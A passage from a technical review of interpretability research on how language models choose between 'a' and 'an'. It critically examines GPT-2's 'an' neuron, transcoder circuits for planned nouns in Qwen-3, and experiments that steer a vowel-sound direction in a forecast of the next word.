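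Miller and Neo also noticed that the neuron's input weights resemble the vector for "an", though less closely than its output weights do. The neuron therefore responds partly to a signal for "an" that is already in the residual stream, and strengthens it. They call it at least partly a "signal boosting" neuron. If they are right, earlier layers have already begun to choose the article, and the neuron amplifies that choice at a late step.

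*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compared the input and output weights of neurons in 12 newer models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. In all 12, "enrichment neurons", which add more of the direction they respond to, were most common in the early and middle layers. Later layers tended to contain neurons that remove the direction they respond to. The "an" neuron, an enrichment neuron in layer 31 of 36, would be unusual under this pattern, but the study did not include GPT-2 and the pattern is only a tendency.

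The neuron could also behave this way whether the model has committed to one noun or is hedging among several. Its activation is a single number, which could be high because "apple" is nearly certain or because "apple", "orange" and "apricot" each have a fair chance. The causal test can't distinguish these cases, because both of its prompts nearly determine the noun. Miller and Neo acknowledged that patching shows the neuron's importance only for that prompt. When asked whether they had tried many small tasks and reported the one that worked, they said that "a" and "an" was the first thing they looked at.

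### Attention heads that activate such neurons

In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied the other half of the problem, which is how attention activates next-token neurons. They use this term for neurons whose output weights closely match one token. An attention layer consists of several heads, each copying a different kind of information from earlier positions. If a head's output has a large dot product with a neuron's input weights, the head is helping to activate that neuron.

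They chose the 40 neurons with the highest congruence in each of the last five layers of GPT-2 Large, then ran 10,000 texts from the Pile through the model to find the 20 that activated each neuron most. They counted an attention head as active on a text if its dot product with the neuron was more than two standard deviations above the average for all heads. Heads active on only some of a neuron's 20 texts were interesting because comparing those texts with the rest might reveal what the head responds to. For a neuron that promotes "as", one head was active after phrases such as "as early" and "as high", but not when the phrase was "such as" or "so long as". For a "number" neuron, one head was active for rankings, as in "number one", and another for identification, as in "passport number".

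The researchers had GPT-4 write an explanation of each head and then use it to predict whether the head would be active on new texts. The average score in GPT-2 Large was 0.575, only slightly better than the 0.5 or so that guessing would give, though some explanations were very good.

Neo and colleagues got firmer evidence from ablation, which meant setting a head's output to zero. This lowered the probability of the neuron's token more on texts where the head had been active than on texts where it hadn't. The difference was statistically clear in GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large. However, the drop was small compared with the original probability, perhaps because other heads have the same effect or compensate when one is removed.

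This makes it plausible that attention heads also activate neuron 892, but the worked examples are words like "as", "number" and "only", not "an". The words before "as" are enough to predict it, so a head could activate the "as" neuron by recognising a familiar phrase. But a head that activates the "an" neuron has to carry information about the noun that follows, or about its first sound.

The method was also weakest on heads that respond when a phrase is repeated and the token that followed it the first time is about to come again. GPT-4 failed to explain these heads. Miller and Neo's pear and apple prompt repeats a whole sentence pattern with one noun changed, so the model may well use such heads there, and they could help it predict that an article comes next.

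### The search for counterparts in other models

Nanda asked for a replication in other models, and later work has mostly found related neurons. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, examined five copies of GPT-2 Medium that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. In all five, neurons that promote a particular set of tokens became more common after about the halfway point of the network. Near the end, neurons that suppress a set of tokens outnumbered them. Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters showed much the same pattern. The "an" neuron, in layer 31 of 36, fits this pattern well.

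Their results also suggest why neuron 892 accounts for only half of the effect. Gurnee and colleagues often found several neurons for the same set of tokens, some promoting and some suppressing it. For example, neurons that suppress years were much more active when the next token was a year. The researchers propose that these neurons make independent errors and together give a better-calibrated estimate than any one of them alone. If articles work the same way, some neurons should suppress "an", and the search for the most congruent neuron would find only those that promote it.

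Newer models are harder to search because most of them use gated neurons. A GPT-2 neuron computes one number from the residual stream, while a gated neuron computes two, passes one of them through the activation function and multiplies the results, so it can push strongly along or against its output direction. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) shows how this affects congruence, using a neuron in the last layer of the open model OLMo-7B. The neuron's output weights match "again", so by Miller and Neo's measure it is an "again" neuron. Yet in about 68 per cent of cases, the signs of its two numbers made it push against "again". It promoted the word most clearly when both numbers were negative, which happened 17 per cent of the time. The strongest of these examples included "once" just before "again".

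None of these studies identifies an "an" neuron in a newer model. The closest counterpart is in Qwen-3, where Hanna and Ameisen find features that promote "a" or "an". They also trace these features back to features for the noun, which Miller and Neo did not do for their neuron.

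## Features for the upcoming noun in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They found features for nouns such as "accountant" that are active before the model writes the article, and they changed the article by changing those features.

### The test sentences

The dataset has 458 descriptions, each meant to fit one particular noun. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the descriptions, and the researchers removed or rewrote unsuitable ones, such as those that were too vague.

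| Type of noun | Takes "a" | Takes "an" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professions | 86 | 22 | 108 |
| Other concrete nouns | 267 | 83 | 350 |
| All | 353 | 105 | 458 |

A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77 per cent of the time, so Hanna and Ameisen report recall separately for each article. The two smallest models always write "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model gets more than 80 per cent of the "an" cases right.

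Each prompt begins with one solved example, drawn at random from the dataset. A full prompt reads "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist. Someone who handles financial records is". Without the example, the models missed the pattern and continued with other tokens. The example signals that an article comes next, so the test mostly measures the choice between "a" and "an". This is an advantage over Miller and Neo's count on ordinary text, where any other word could also come next. However, about three in four randomly drawn examples contain "a", which may push the models slightly toward "a".

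### Transcoders

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, developed the use of transcoders for tracing circuits through MLPs. A transcoder receives the same input as one of the model's MLPs, a vector **h**, and approximates that MLP's output in two steps:

**z** = *f*(W_enc **h** + **b**_enc)

**h̃′** = W_dec **z** + **b**_dec

The first equation computes **z**, a list of feature activations. The function *f* is ReLU in the Qwen-3 transcoders, so no activation is negative. The second equation multiplies each activation by that feature's output vector, a column of W_dec, and adds the results. The sum **h̃′** should be close to the MLP's real output **h′**.

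Training adjusts the W matrices and **b** vectors while the language model stays fixed. It reduces the squared difference between **h′** and **h̃′** and penalizes large activations in **z**, so most features are zero on any given input. Each Qwen-3 transcoder has 163,840 features, many more than the entries in its input vector, so there is less pressure for one feature to represent several things.

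An older tool, the sparse autoencoder, also splits activations into features, but it reconstructs the activations at a single point in the network and doesn't model what the MLP computes. Each feature usually combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear response, so tracing one feature's effect on another through an MLP produces a circuit that is too large to use or that mixes what happens on a single input with what happens in general. A transcoder avoids this by replacing the whole MLP. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as sparse autoencoders.

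To interpret a feature, Hanna and Ameisen look at the texts that activate it most. They also list the tokens that its output vector most promotes or suppresses, using the same kind of dot product as Miller and Neo's congruence score.

### How to compute a feature circuit

A feature circuit is a graph of which features affect which others on one prompt. Hanna and Ameisen build these graphs with an algorithm that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed at Anthropic and describe in *Circuit Tracing*. They run the algorithm with an open-source library. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the library and reports tests on models of up to 14 billion parameters.

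The algorithm first builds a local replacement model. It swaps each MLP for its transcoder plus an error term, which is the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder does not reproduce on the given prompt. The replacement therefore gives exactly the same output as the original model, but only on that prompt, because the error terms would be different on any other.

The algorithm then freezes two other parts of the computation at the values they had on the prompt. One is the attention patterns, the numbers that determine how much each position draws from each earlier one. The other is the set of denominators used in normalization, a step that rescales the residual stream before each block. Normally both depend on the activations themselves, which makes the effect of one feature on another hard to isolate. Once they are constant, a feature's direct effect on the input of a later feature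 is linear, so doubling its activation doubles the effect:

direct effect of *s* on *t* = activation of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*

The weight measures how well the output vector of *s* lines up with the input vector of *t*, after any changes the frozen attention makes along the way. As a made-up example, if a feature for "accountant" has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a later feature, it adds 2 to that feature's input. For an output logit, the calculation replaces the input vector with the token's vector minus the average over the vocabulary. An effect is direct if it doesn't pass through another feature, and indirect if it does.

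Hanna and Ameisen keep no more than the 7,500 most influential features for each prompt. Computing one circuit takes a few seconds for the smallest model and a minute or two for the largest.

### The "accountant" circuit

In the 14-billion-parameter model's circuit for the financial-records prompt, the words of the description activate features for accounting at "is", although neither "accountant" nor "accounting" appears in the prompt. These features activate others that Hanna and Ameisen label *say "acc"*, which promote the beginning of the noun. The *say "acc"* features then activate features labelled *say "a/an"*, which directly promote the correct article, and the model writes "an".

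All these steps take place in one forward pass, the single run through the layers that produces one token. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, an earlier version of the study, included this condition in its definition of planning. At "is", the model cannot draft the sentence and check it before producing the next token.

Hanna and Ameisen report that the noun features represent a word whether or not the model is about to write it, so they don't seem to be specific to planning. This makes them easy to recognise but harder to interpret, because a feature for accounting could be active at "is" only because the sentence is about accounting. To count as part of a plan, the feature must also help cause the article and the noun, which the circuit alone can't establish.

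The circuit, as Hanna and Ameisen describe it, also doesn't explain how features for the noun activate the right article features, because it has no separate feature for words that begin with a vowel sound. The article features might respond to a property that such words share, or the model might have learned a separate connection for each of many nouns. Kim and Lee look for a shared property.

### Picking out noun features by rule

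Hanna and Ameisen labelled features by hand in only some of the circuits. To test all 458 prompts, they needed an automatic rule. A feature counts as a planning feature if it is active at the last token of the prompt and meets at least one of two conditions:

- it promotes the planned word or the beginning of that word;
- the planned word appears in 5 of the 10 texts on which the feature is most active.

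The rule picked out features similar to those Hanna and Ameisen had found by hand. It is still a loose definition of a plan, because the second condition can admit a feature for a topic. Many texts about accounting contain the word "accountant", so a feature for accounting could qualify even though it might support "auditor" as well. The rule also counts only features for the noun they expected, so it misses features specific to another candidate, such as "bookkeeper". On some prompts, they found no features for the expected noun.

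### How much influence passes through the noun features

The first test measures how much of the circuit's influence passes through the planning features on its way from the prompt to the output. Ameisen and colleagues compute influence by removing the minus signs from the direct effects, or setting negative effects to zero, and then rescaling them so that the effects on each node add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the effects along it. If a noun feature supplies 0.2 of the input to an article feature, and the article feature supplies 0.3 of the input to a logit, that path has a strength of 0.06. If *M* is the table of rescaled direct effects and *I* is the identity matrix, the total over paths of every length is

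*M* + *M*² + *M*³ + … = (*I* − *M*)⁻¹ − *I*

Hanna and Ameisen found that the planning features carry only a small share of the influence. This share tends to be larger when the model chooses correctly on prompts where "an" is correct, but slightly larger when it chooses incorrectly on prompts where "a" is correct. The two kinds of prompt nevertheless have about the same number of planning features.

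Features for the upcoming noun can be important even if they carry only a small share of the influence on the output. Much of that influence probably passes through features that signal the need for an article and raise the logits of "a" and "an" together. Those features don't affect the choice between the two forms, which depends on the difference between their logits, so a few features that change this difference can decide the article.

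The reversed result for "a" is harder to explain. Some planning features may support a related word as well as the expected one. For example, a feature for the legal profession could qualify as a planning feature because "lawyer" appears in its top texts, but also push the model toward "an attorney". This would make "an" more likely on a prompt the researchers had marked as calling for "a".

The middle-sized models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, often fail, apparently in part because they don't activate the planning features for the noun enough. When they wrongly choose "a", far fewer of these features are active than when they correctly choose "an". The two smallest models seldom have many active on these prompts, and the largest has many whether it succeeds or fails.

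### Removing and boosting the features

Influence scores describe the replacement model, so Hanna and Ameisen also changed features in the real one. To do this they compute how a change in the features would alter the transcoder's output, then add that difference to the output of the real MLP. If **z** holds the original activations and **z′** the altered ones, they add

Δ = W_dec(**z′** − **z**)

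This way, the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder doesn't capture stays in place.

Two interventions on each model changed the strength of its planning features. The first set these features to zero where the model had chosen the right article, which lowered the probability of "an" on "an" prompts. The second multiplied them by five where the model had chosen the wrong article. This sharply raised the probability of "an" on "an" prompts, with a slightly greater gain in larger models. Neither intervention had much effect on "a" prompts.

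The ablation is more informative than the boosting because it tests what the features do at their normal strength. It also counts against a direct link from "financial records" to "an" that bypasses the noun, since removing the noun features would then make little difference. Boosting shows that the features can change the article when they are unusually strong. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, it also shows that the connections from noun to article already exist, although the noun features are often too weak to affect the article. Boosting multiplies a feature's activation by five, so it has no effect where no planning feature is active.

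Some of these comparisons rest on few or no cases. The two smallest models always write "a", so they have no correct "an" answers for testing ablation and no failed "a" prompts for testing boosting. The largest model fails on fewer than 21 of the 105 "an" prompts, and its boosting result comes only from those.

As a control, Hanna and Ameisen repeated both interventions on randomly chosen features. For a prompt with six planning features, for example, they picked six at random from all the features active at the last token. Setting these to zero occasionally made the models' choices worse, and multiplying them by five didn't improve the choices. Disturbing the model therefore doesn't explain the main result on its own.

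The control is less useful for showing that the effect depends on the particular noun, because a random feature might represent punctuation or sentence structure and might be only weakly active. A more informative test would boost similarly strong features for a related noun that takes the other article. For example, boosting "bookkeeper" on the financial-records prompt should make "a" more likely. Hanna and Ameisen swap features between prompts in this way in a separate experiment on Chinese measure words.

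### Why the effect appears for "an" and hardly for "a"

Hanna and Ameisen attribute the difference between the articles to how common they are. In their account, "a" is the default because it is more common, so a model needs information about the noun mainly when it has to choose "an". This is plausible, but much of the difference could also come from how they measure the effect.

They report changes in probability, and probability changes very little when it is already close to 1. Suppose the model has only two options and a general preference for "a" worth 4 logits. Suppose also that noun features always add 5 logits in favour of the correct article. (All the values here are invented.)

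| Noun | Correct article's lead | Its probability | Lead without noun features | Its probability | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| accountant | 1 | .73 | −4 | .02 | .71 |
| bookkeeper | 9 | .9999 | 4 | .98 | .02 |

The noun features have exactly the same effect on the logits in both rows, but removing them appears to matter for "accountant" and hardly at all for "bookkeeper". The small effects on "a" therefore do not prove that models ignore nouns that take "a". Measuring the change in the logit difference would avoid this problem.

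The influence scores give some independent support to Hanna and Ameisen's explanation, because the planning features have no more influence when the model correctly chooses "a" than when it fails. The explanation also fits the training loss, since anticipating the noun lowers the loss mostly where the next word is "an".

### Whether the noun features promote "an" directly

A feature for "accountant" might affect the article without any of the intermediate steps in the circuit. If its output vector happened to resemble the vector for "an", the feature would raise the logit of "an" whenever it was active. The model would then need only a general mechanism that raises the logits of both articles where an article belongs, and the *say "a/an"* features would be unnecessary.

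Hanna and Ameisen tested this by repeating their interventions while holding all the model's other features at their original values, so a change in the noun features could affect the logits directly but not through later features. The effects became much weaker. Ablation did less harm, and multiplying the noun features by five lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it.

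This counts strongly against the objection. If resembling "an" were enough, boosting the noun features should still have helped reliably. The remaining harm from ablation suggests that the features have some direct effect, but later steps clearly matter more.

The test doesn't identify those steps, though, because it holds every other feature fixed. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the *say "a/an"* features play an important part, and their circuits support this. A more precise test would hold only those features fixed and let everything else respond.

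The objection also weakens the case for planning less than it may seem. Even if the noun feature promoted "an" directly, it would still represent a later word and cause the model to choose a suitable article. The test therefore mostly helps show how the mechanism works, and it favours a route with at least one step between the noun feature and the article.

### Whether "an accountant" is a stored phrase

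Hanna and Ameisen also consider the objection that the model has stored "an accountant" as a single unit. They answer it with sentences like "there is 1 dog left", where the larger models choose the right verb using features for the number that follows.

They conclude that Qwen-3 learns to plan separately for different tasks rather than having one general planning circuit. If so, success with "is" and "are" gives only limited support for a particular explanation of "a" and "an", which weakens the reply.

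Other results are more convincing. Models sometimes write the expected noun even after the researchers force the wrong article, so the noun can't depend entirely on a stored phrase that begins with the right article. The direct-effect test is also some evidence against stored phrases. If the noun features represented the phrase "an accountant", one might expect them to promote "an" directly, although a model could also retrieve the phrase through intermediate features.

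The best evidence against stored phrases comes from Kim and Lee, who find that changing an invented token can change the article that a model chooses for it. No model could have stored a phrase containing a token it had never seen. They studied Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma models, so the result may not hold for Qwen-3, but it makes stored phrases an unlikely explanation for article choice in general. A model may still store very common phrases, such as "an hour". Comparing common and rare nouns within the 105 "an" prompts would be a simple way to check.

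### Steering the same features in stories

The interventions described so far measured effects on the article, but Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning also requires the same representation to cause the later noun. To test this in contexts that didn't call for the noun, they boosted planning features from the article task while models continued openings from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They then checked whether the planned noun appeared and whether "a" or "an" came before it.

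The models often wrote the noun but much less often put an indefinite article before it. The frequent nouns support forward planning, because they show that the features can make a model produce the word they represent. Hanna and Ameisen take the lower rate of indefinite articles as further evidence that the features don't promote "a" or "an" directly.

The result also suggests that noun features affect the article only where the context already makes an indefinite article likely. In the financial-records prompt, one is likely after "is", and the solved example makes it more so. In a story, the model could just as correctly write "the accountant" or "her accountant". The noun features could help choose between "a" and "an" without making an indefinite article more likely.

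The missing articles could also be the result of steering so strong that it pushed the model straight to the noun. In a related experiment, Hanna and Ameisen steered models toward words such as "night" and "dream", using features they had found in circuits for rhyming poetry. They set the features to 3, 5 or 7 times their original values. Sometimes the model wrote text that led naturally to the word, as in "She saw a cat in the night" or "a recurring dream". When the steering was too strong, the model could write the word where it didn't fit, or write nothing else. Even in the largest of the five models, only 10 per cent of outputs contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the preceding text to suit it.

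The evidence for the two halves of the definition therefore comes from different texts. Noun features were shown to change the article after a description, and to produce the noun in a story. To test both on the same text, researchers could remove the "accountant" features at "is" in the original prompt, supply "an", and check whether the model writes "auditor" instead of "accountant".

### What the circuits leave out

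Transcoders reproduce the MLPs imperfectly, and the graph represents the missing part as error nodes. These affect other nodes, but the graph doesn't show what produces them. The problem is greater with the single-layer transcoders used for Qwen-3. Ameisen and colleagues prefer cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the output of several layers. On one prompt for an 18-layer model, they traced 61 per cent of the influence back to the words of the prompt with cross-layer transcoders, but only 37 per cent with single-layer ones. There are no matching figures for the article prompts, but the "accountant" circuit is certainly incomplete.

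The direct-effect test is less vulnerable to these errors. If an intervention works normally but fails when later parts of the model can't change in response, some later step must exist, even if the transcoders missed it. Hanna and Ameisen make this point in their work on Chinese measure words, and the same reasoning applies to "a" and "an".

Because attention is frozen, the circuit includes the information that attention carried to "is" but doesn't explain why attention selected it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". Their graph shows that the model writes "Sally" because the name came earlier, but it doesn't show how the model found the name by matching the two uses of "Aunt". The article prompts could involve a similar process, because each one contains a solved example with the same sentence pattern. The model may use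 that example to determine that an article comes next, and the circuit would not explain how.

The graphs also show only active features. If the "accountant" features worked partly by switching off a feature that promotes "a", that feature would not appear in the graph for "an". This possibility matters because the models default so strongly to "a".

Even a complete graph describes the replacement model, which could reach the same output as the original model by a different route. Ameisen and colleagues tested this in their own models by making the same changes to the original and the replacement. The effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged more with each layer after that. The interventions on the original Qwen-3 models are therefore better evidence than the circuit diagrams.

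People have to decide what the features mean. Ameisen and colleagues say that human labels are usually too coarse to match exactly when a feature is active, and that no automatic method they tried grouped features well enough for all their purposes. Hanna and Ameisen reduce this problem for the noun features by using a program to select them according to a rule. They identified the *say "a/an"* features by hand, so the evidence that noun features affect the article is stronger than the evidence for the exact steps in between.

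## Reading and altering the forecast of the next word

The circuits in Qwen-3 do not show whether the model chooses the article using a property shared by words that start with a vowel sound. Kim and Lee looked for such a property in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-3-1B. They then tested whether changing the property changes the article, and whether the models anticipate the word after the article when choosing between "a" and "an".

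### A direction for the first sound

Every token in the vocabulary has an embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input. Kim and Lee looked for a direction **d** in embedding space that separates vowel-initial from consonant-initial words. A word's score along this direction is the dot product of its embedding with **d**.

A word's first letter usually shows whether the word begins with a vowel sound, so a classifier could do well by using only that letter. The classifier was therefore trained on regular words, such as "apple" and "banana", and tested on exceptions, such as "hour" and "university". A classifier that relied on the first letter would get every exception wrong.

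| Model | Regular words | Accuracy on regular words | Exceptions correct | Accuracy after removing **d** | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8,934 | 99.89% | 41 of 41 | 40.8% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8,915 | 99.85% | 39 of 41 | 38.3% | 59.4% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 9,873 | 99.93% | 49 of 50 | 51.7% | 56.9% |

The accuracy figures come from cross-validation, in which each word is held out of the training set in turn. The only mistakes on the exceptions were "heir" and "honors" in Qwen and the fragment "hei" in Gemma.

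To see whether the same information exists anywhere else in the embeddings, they removed the component along **d** from each embedding **e**:

**e′** = **e** − (**e** · **d**)**d**

A new classifier trained on what remained did worse than chance. Chance is not 50 per cent because the classes are unequal, so Kim and Lee measured it by shuffling the labels. The below-chance result probably comes from the procedure. Kim and Lee had fitted **d** to all the regular words, so removing it evens out the two classes across the whole set, and any difference left in one part of the data tends to be reversed in the rest. A small neural network, which can pick up patterns that a linear classifier misses, also stayed near chance on the exceptions.

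Kim and Lee labelled tokens "vowel-initial" or "consonant-initial" by counting which article came before each one in English Wikipedia, not by using recordings or a pronunciation dictionary. They kept tokens that followed the same article at least 95 per cent of the time, and they acknowledge that this method can introduce noise. A more serious problem is that a direction for "comes after *an*" would pass the test just as well as a direction for vowel sounds.

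Such a direction also has an obvious way to develop, because these three models use the same vector to represent a token on input and to compute its logit on output. Once "an" is in the text, the model has to raise the logits of thousands of vowel-initial words together, and this is easy if their vectors all share a component. The two descriptions of **d** are almost equivalent for choosing an article, but they lead to different predictions about how the model answers questions about pronunciation.

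Embeddings contain information about sound that doesn't depend on articles. In *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025) trained a probe on the embeddings of Llama-3.2-1B, using labels from a pronunciation dictionary. It predicted the correct speech sounds for about 96 per cent of words, compared with 42 per cent for the same probe on random embeddings. The probe predicted which sounds a word contains, but not which one comes first.

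### Articles for invented words

To test whether **d** affects the choice of article, Kim and Lee adapted Jean Berko's 1958 "wug" test, in which people form the plurals of made-up words. People can't have memorised the plural of "wug", so a correct answer shows that they are applying a general pattern.

They made 500 artificial embeddings for each model. Each one started as a random vector from a distribution with the same average and spread as the embeddings of real words. They removed its component along **d** and added back a chosen amount *α*:

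invented embedding = random vector without its **d** component + *α***d**

Each invented word had 30 versions that differed only in *α*, ranging from more consonant-like than the average consonant-initial word to more vowel-like than the average vowel-initial one. The invented words were about as far from the centre of the real words as real words are, but they weren't close copies of any token in the vocabulary. In Llama, the average cosine similarity to the nearest token was 0.23 for invented words and 0.68 for real ones.

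The researchers assigned each embedding to a reserved token and placed that token in a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ___". They asked the model to translate the sentence into English, started its answer with "I saw", and recorded the next token. The Chinese sentence does not indicate which article to use.

The models chose "a" for almost every invented word when its score was the average for consonant-initial words, and "an" for most of them when it was the average for vowel-initial words. Only the component along **d** differed between the versions of a word, so it must have caused the change.

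But the noun was already in the prompt, so the model could retrieve its embedding through attention, much as GPT-2 Large could retrieve that of "apple" in Miller and Neo's prompt. The model still had to predict that the noun would come directly after the article, but it didn't have to identify the noun without having seen it. The test therefore shows that the component along **d** of a word in the prompt affects the choice of article, but not that the model has this information about a word it has only predicted.

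McLaughlin and colleagues found an attention head in Llama-3.2-1B that may carry information about how words sound. They asked the model for words that rhyme with a given word and patched each attention head and MLP between prompts with different words. One head in layer 12 scored 0.48, where 1 means that patching restores the whole difference, and no other component scored above 0.19. The head drew on the given word, and its output promoted tokens that sound similar. A head like this could carry the first sound of an invented noun to the position where the model chooses the article, but the experiments on articles did not test for one.

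### Predicting the word after the article

Kim and Lee used a method called FutureLens to test whether the models anticipate a word that isn't in the prompt. Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Future Lens* to measure how much information a single hidden state (the residual stream at one position after one layer) contains about the token after next.

One of their examples is "Madison Square Garden is located in", which a model should continue with "New York". They trained a linear map to estimate, from the hidden state at "in", the final hidden state the model will have one position later, at "New". The model's own output step then converts this estimate into a prediction, ideally "York".

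The experiments used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The linear map beat a baseline that used only which tokens tend to follow each other and was right 20.1 per cent of the time. A stronger method, which transplanted the hidden state into a run on a specially trained prompt, correctly predicted the token after next in about 48 per cent of cases. Kim and Lee use the linear map.

In their experiments, the map starts from the hidden state **h** at the last token before the article. They train a separate matrix W and vector **b** for each layer:

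forecast state = W**h** + **b**

The model's output step turns the forecast state into a probability *Q*(*w*) for every token *w*. Training compares this with *P*(*w*), the probability that the model gives the token once the article is in the text. The loss is the average over examples of

Σ *P*(*w*) ln [*P*(*w*) / *Q*(*w*)], summed over the vocabulary

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The map therefore has to reproduce all the model's probabilities for the following word, so the forecast can include several candidates.

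Kim and Lee also required W to be orthogonal, so it can rotate or reflect vectors but not stretch them. The inverse of W is then its transpose, Wᵀ. This let them convert a direction in the forecast into the matching direction in the present state, which they needed for the steering experiment. Orthogonal maps reached about the same peak accuracy in the late layers as unrestricted ones.

The dataset for each model had 90,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples from Wikipedia, with equal numbers of "a" and "an". Each example had two consecutive sentences, with the article in the second. In the best layers, which were late in the model, the map's top five predictions included the correct following word about 90 per cent of the time.

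As a control, they repeated the procedure with a random word in place of the article. In one example, the map had to predict "particles" from the state just before "atomic". Top-five agreement was much lower than for articles. They later ran both versions on Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers and 70 billion parameters, and agreement peaked at 81.8 per cent for articles and 45.1 per cent for random words.

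The control is important because the map itself can learn part of the task. Wu and colleagues note that this is known to make probes overestimate how much a model represents, and that probe results are more informative when compared with a sensible baseline. Even a rotation could learn some common word sequences, but the random-word results suggest that this doesn't account for most of the accuracy before articles.

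These results don't show that the information is there to help choose the article. A word like "atomic" provides a good deal of evidence about what comes next, which a forecast made before it lacks. "An" adds very little to the evidence the model already had about the noun. The gap between 81.8 and 45.1 per cent could reflect this difference. A closer comparison would use "the", which also adds little but doesn't depend on the next sound. If the map predicted nouns equally well before "the", the forecast would look like a general result of predicting text, and choosing articles would be just one of its uses.

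The accuracy figures also apply only to passages where the model's top prediction was right for both the article and the following word, which leaves out many cases where the noun was uncertain. Pal and colleagues used a looser filter, requiring only the next token to be correct, and found that accuracy still rose sharply with the model's confidence. Their best method correctly predicted the token after next in 26 per cent of cases when GPT-J gave its next token a probability below 30 per cent, and in 95 per cent when the probability was above 90 per cent.

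A score based on the top five predictions is also generous. In the bookkeeping example, a map that listed "accountant", "bookkeeper", "cashier", "treasurer" and "auditor" in any order would count as correct every time. A score of about 90 per cent is therefore good evidence that the models narrow down the following word in predictable text, but much weaker evidence about ordinary writing or about whether the models have chosen a single word.

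### Changing the forecast to change the article

Kim and Lee next altered the sound component of the forecast and checked whether the article changed with it. Because the three smaller models use the same vectors for input and output, moving the forecast state along **d** raises the logits of vowel-initial words relative to those of consonant-initial words. To make this change from the position before the article, they used the inverse map to find a direction in the present state:

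**s** = Wᵀ**d**

If they move the present state by an amount *c* along **s**, the forecast moves by the same amount along **d**:

W(**h** + *c***s**) + **b** = W**h** + **b** + *c*WWᵀ**d** = forecast state + *c***d**

For each layer, they measured the average component along **s** in training examples with "a" and in those with "an". On test examples where the model preferred "a", they replaced this component with the average for "an" and ran the remaining layers. They did the reverse where the model preferred "an", using 1,000 test examples in each direction. These changes are moderate because they give the state a value typical of the other article. Hanna and Ameisen, by contrast, multiplied their noun features by five.

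Steering flipped the article in roughly 84 to 90 per cent of cases at each model's most responsive layer. In Llama-3.3-70B, steering at layer 78 flipped 79.7 per cent of the "a" cases and 92.5 per cent of the "an" cases, an average of 86.1 per cent. This model has separate input and output vectors, so the researchers fitted **d** to the output vectors. The intervention therefore works at a much larger scale and doesn't depend on shared vectors.

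Kim and Lee conclude that the models forecast the following word and use its sound to choose the article. The flips show that something along **s** strongly affects the article, but it is less certain that it does so as part of a forecast.

### Whether steering writes the article directly

The steering only works in the last few layers, although the map can predict the following word from earlier layers. This is not necessarily a problem, because the model may first represent the noun by its meaning and work out its sound near the end. Adding a sound component earlier would then have no effect. In GPT-2 Large, too, the preference for "an" only became visible in layer 31 of 36.

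But the timing also fits a simpler account, in which **s** is largely the direction that the model uses to output the article itself. After the last layer, only a final rescaling and the conversion to logits remain. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, call this last state the readout and show that with two possible answers, almost exactly one direction in it determines which answer is ahead. For articles, this direction is the output vector of "an" minus that of "a", adjusted for the fixed weights in the rescaling step. If **r** is that direction, then at the last layer

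"an" is ahead of "a" when **h** · **r** > 0

Moving **h** by *c* along **s** changes this product by *c*(**s** · **r**). If **s** were perpendicular to **r**, steering at the last layer could never change which article has the higher logit. Any flips at that layer therefore mean that **s** has a component along **r** and changes the articles' logits directly, since the model has no later layer in which it could use the sound of a forecast noun.

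For the Italian version of the experiment, Kim and Lee report their flips at this point, the final layer. The Llama-3.3-70B result comes from slightly earlier in the model, but a change to the residual stream there still passes directly to the output as well as into the remaining layers.

Their training of the map could easily produce such an overlap. In the examples they kept, the model's preferred article always matched the text, and the following word nearly always suited that article. By the late layers, the present state already contains a preference for one article along **r**. Whenever that preference is for "an", the map has to forecast vowel-initial words. The map could do this simply by rotating **r** into **d**. The inverse map would then turn **d** back into **r**, and steering would overwrite the model's choice of article without affecting any forecast the model uses.

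This account also explains why steering fails in the middle layers. The model has not yet formed its preference along **r** there, so the map cannot learn such a link.

The paper has no control that rules this out. Kim and Lee don't report how closely **s** and **r** align, or what happens when they steer along the article's own output direction. They also don't report steering along a random direction, which matters less. A general disturbance might stop the model from writing an article, but it would be unlikely to produce the opposite article in more than four out of five cases.

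One could test the account by removing the part of **s** that lies along **r** and steering with the rest several layers before the end. If the articles still flipped, later layers would have to be converting information about sound into a choice of article. Hanna and Ameisen's test of direct effects in Qwen-3 suggests such an intermediate step. Their test is better evidence that an expected noun influences the article, although they did not look at the noun's sound.

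Steering along a single direction can also mislead researchers by changing the output as expected, but through a pathway that the model wasn't using. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that a direction can combine two parts that are unrelated in the model. One part differs between two inputs but has no influence on the output. The other can influence the output but normally has the same value for both inputs. When a researcher copies the value along the combined direction from one input to the other, the difference in the first part also changes the second part, which then changes the output.

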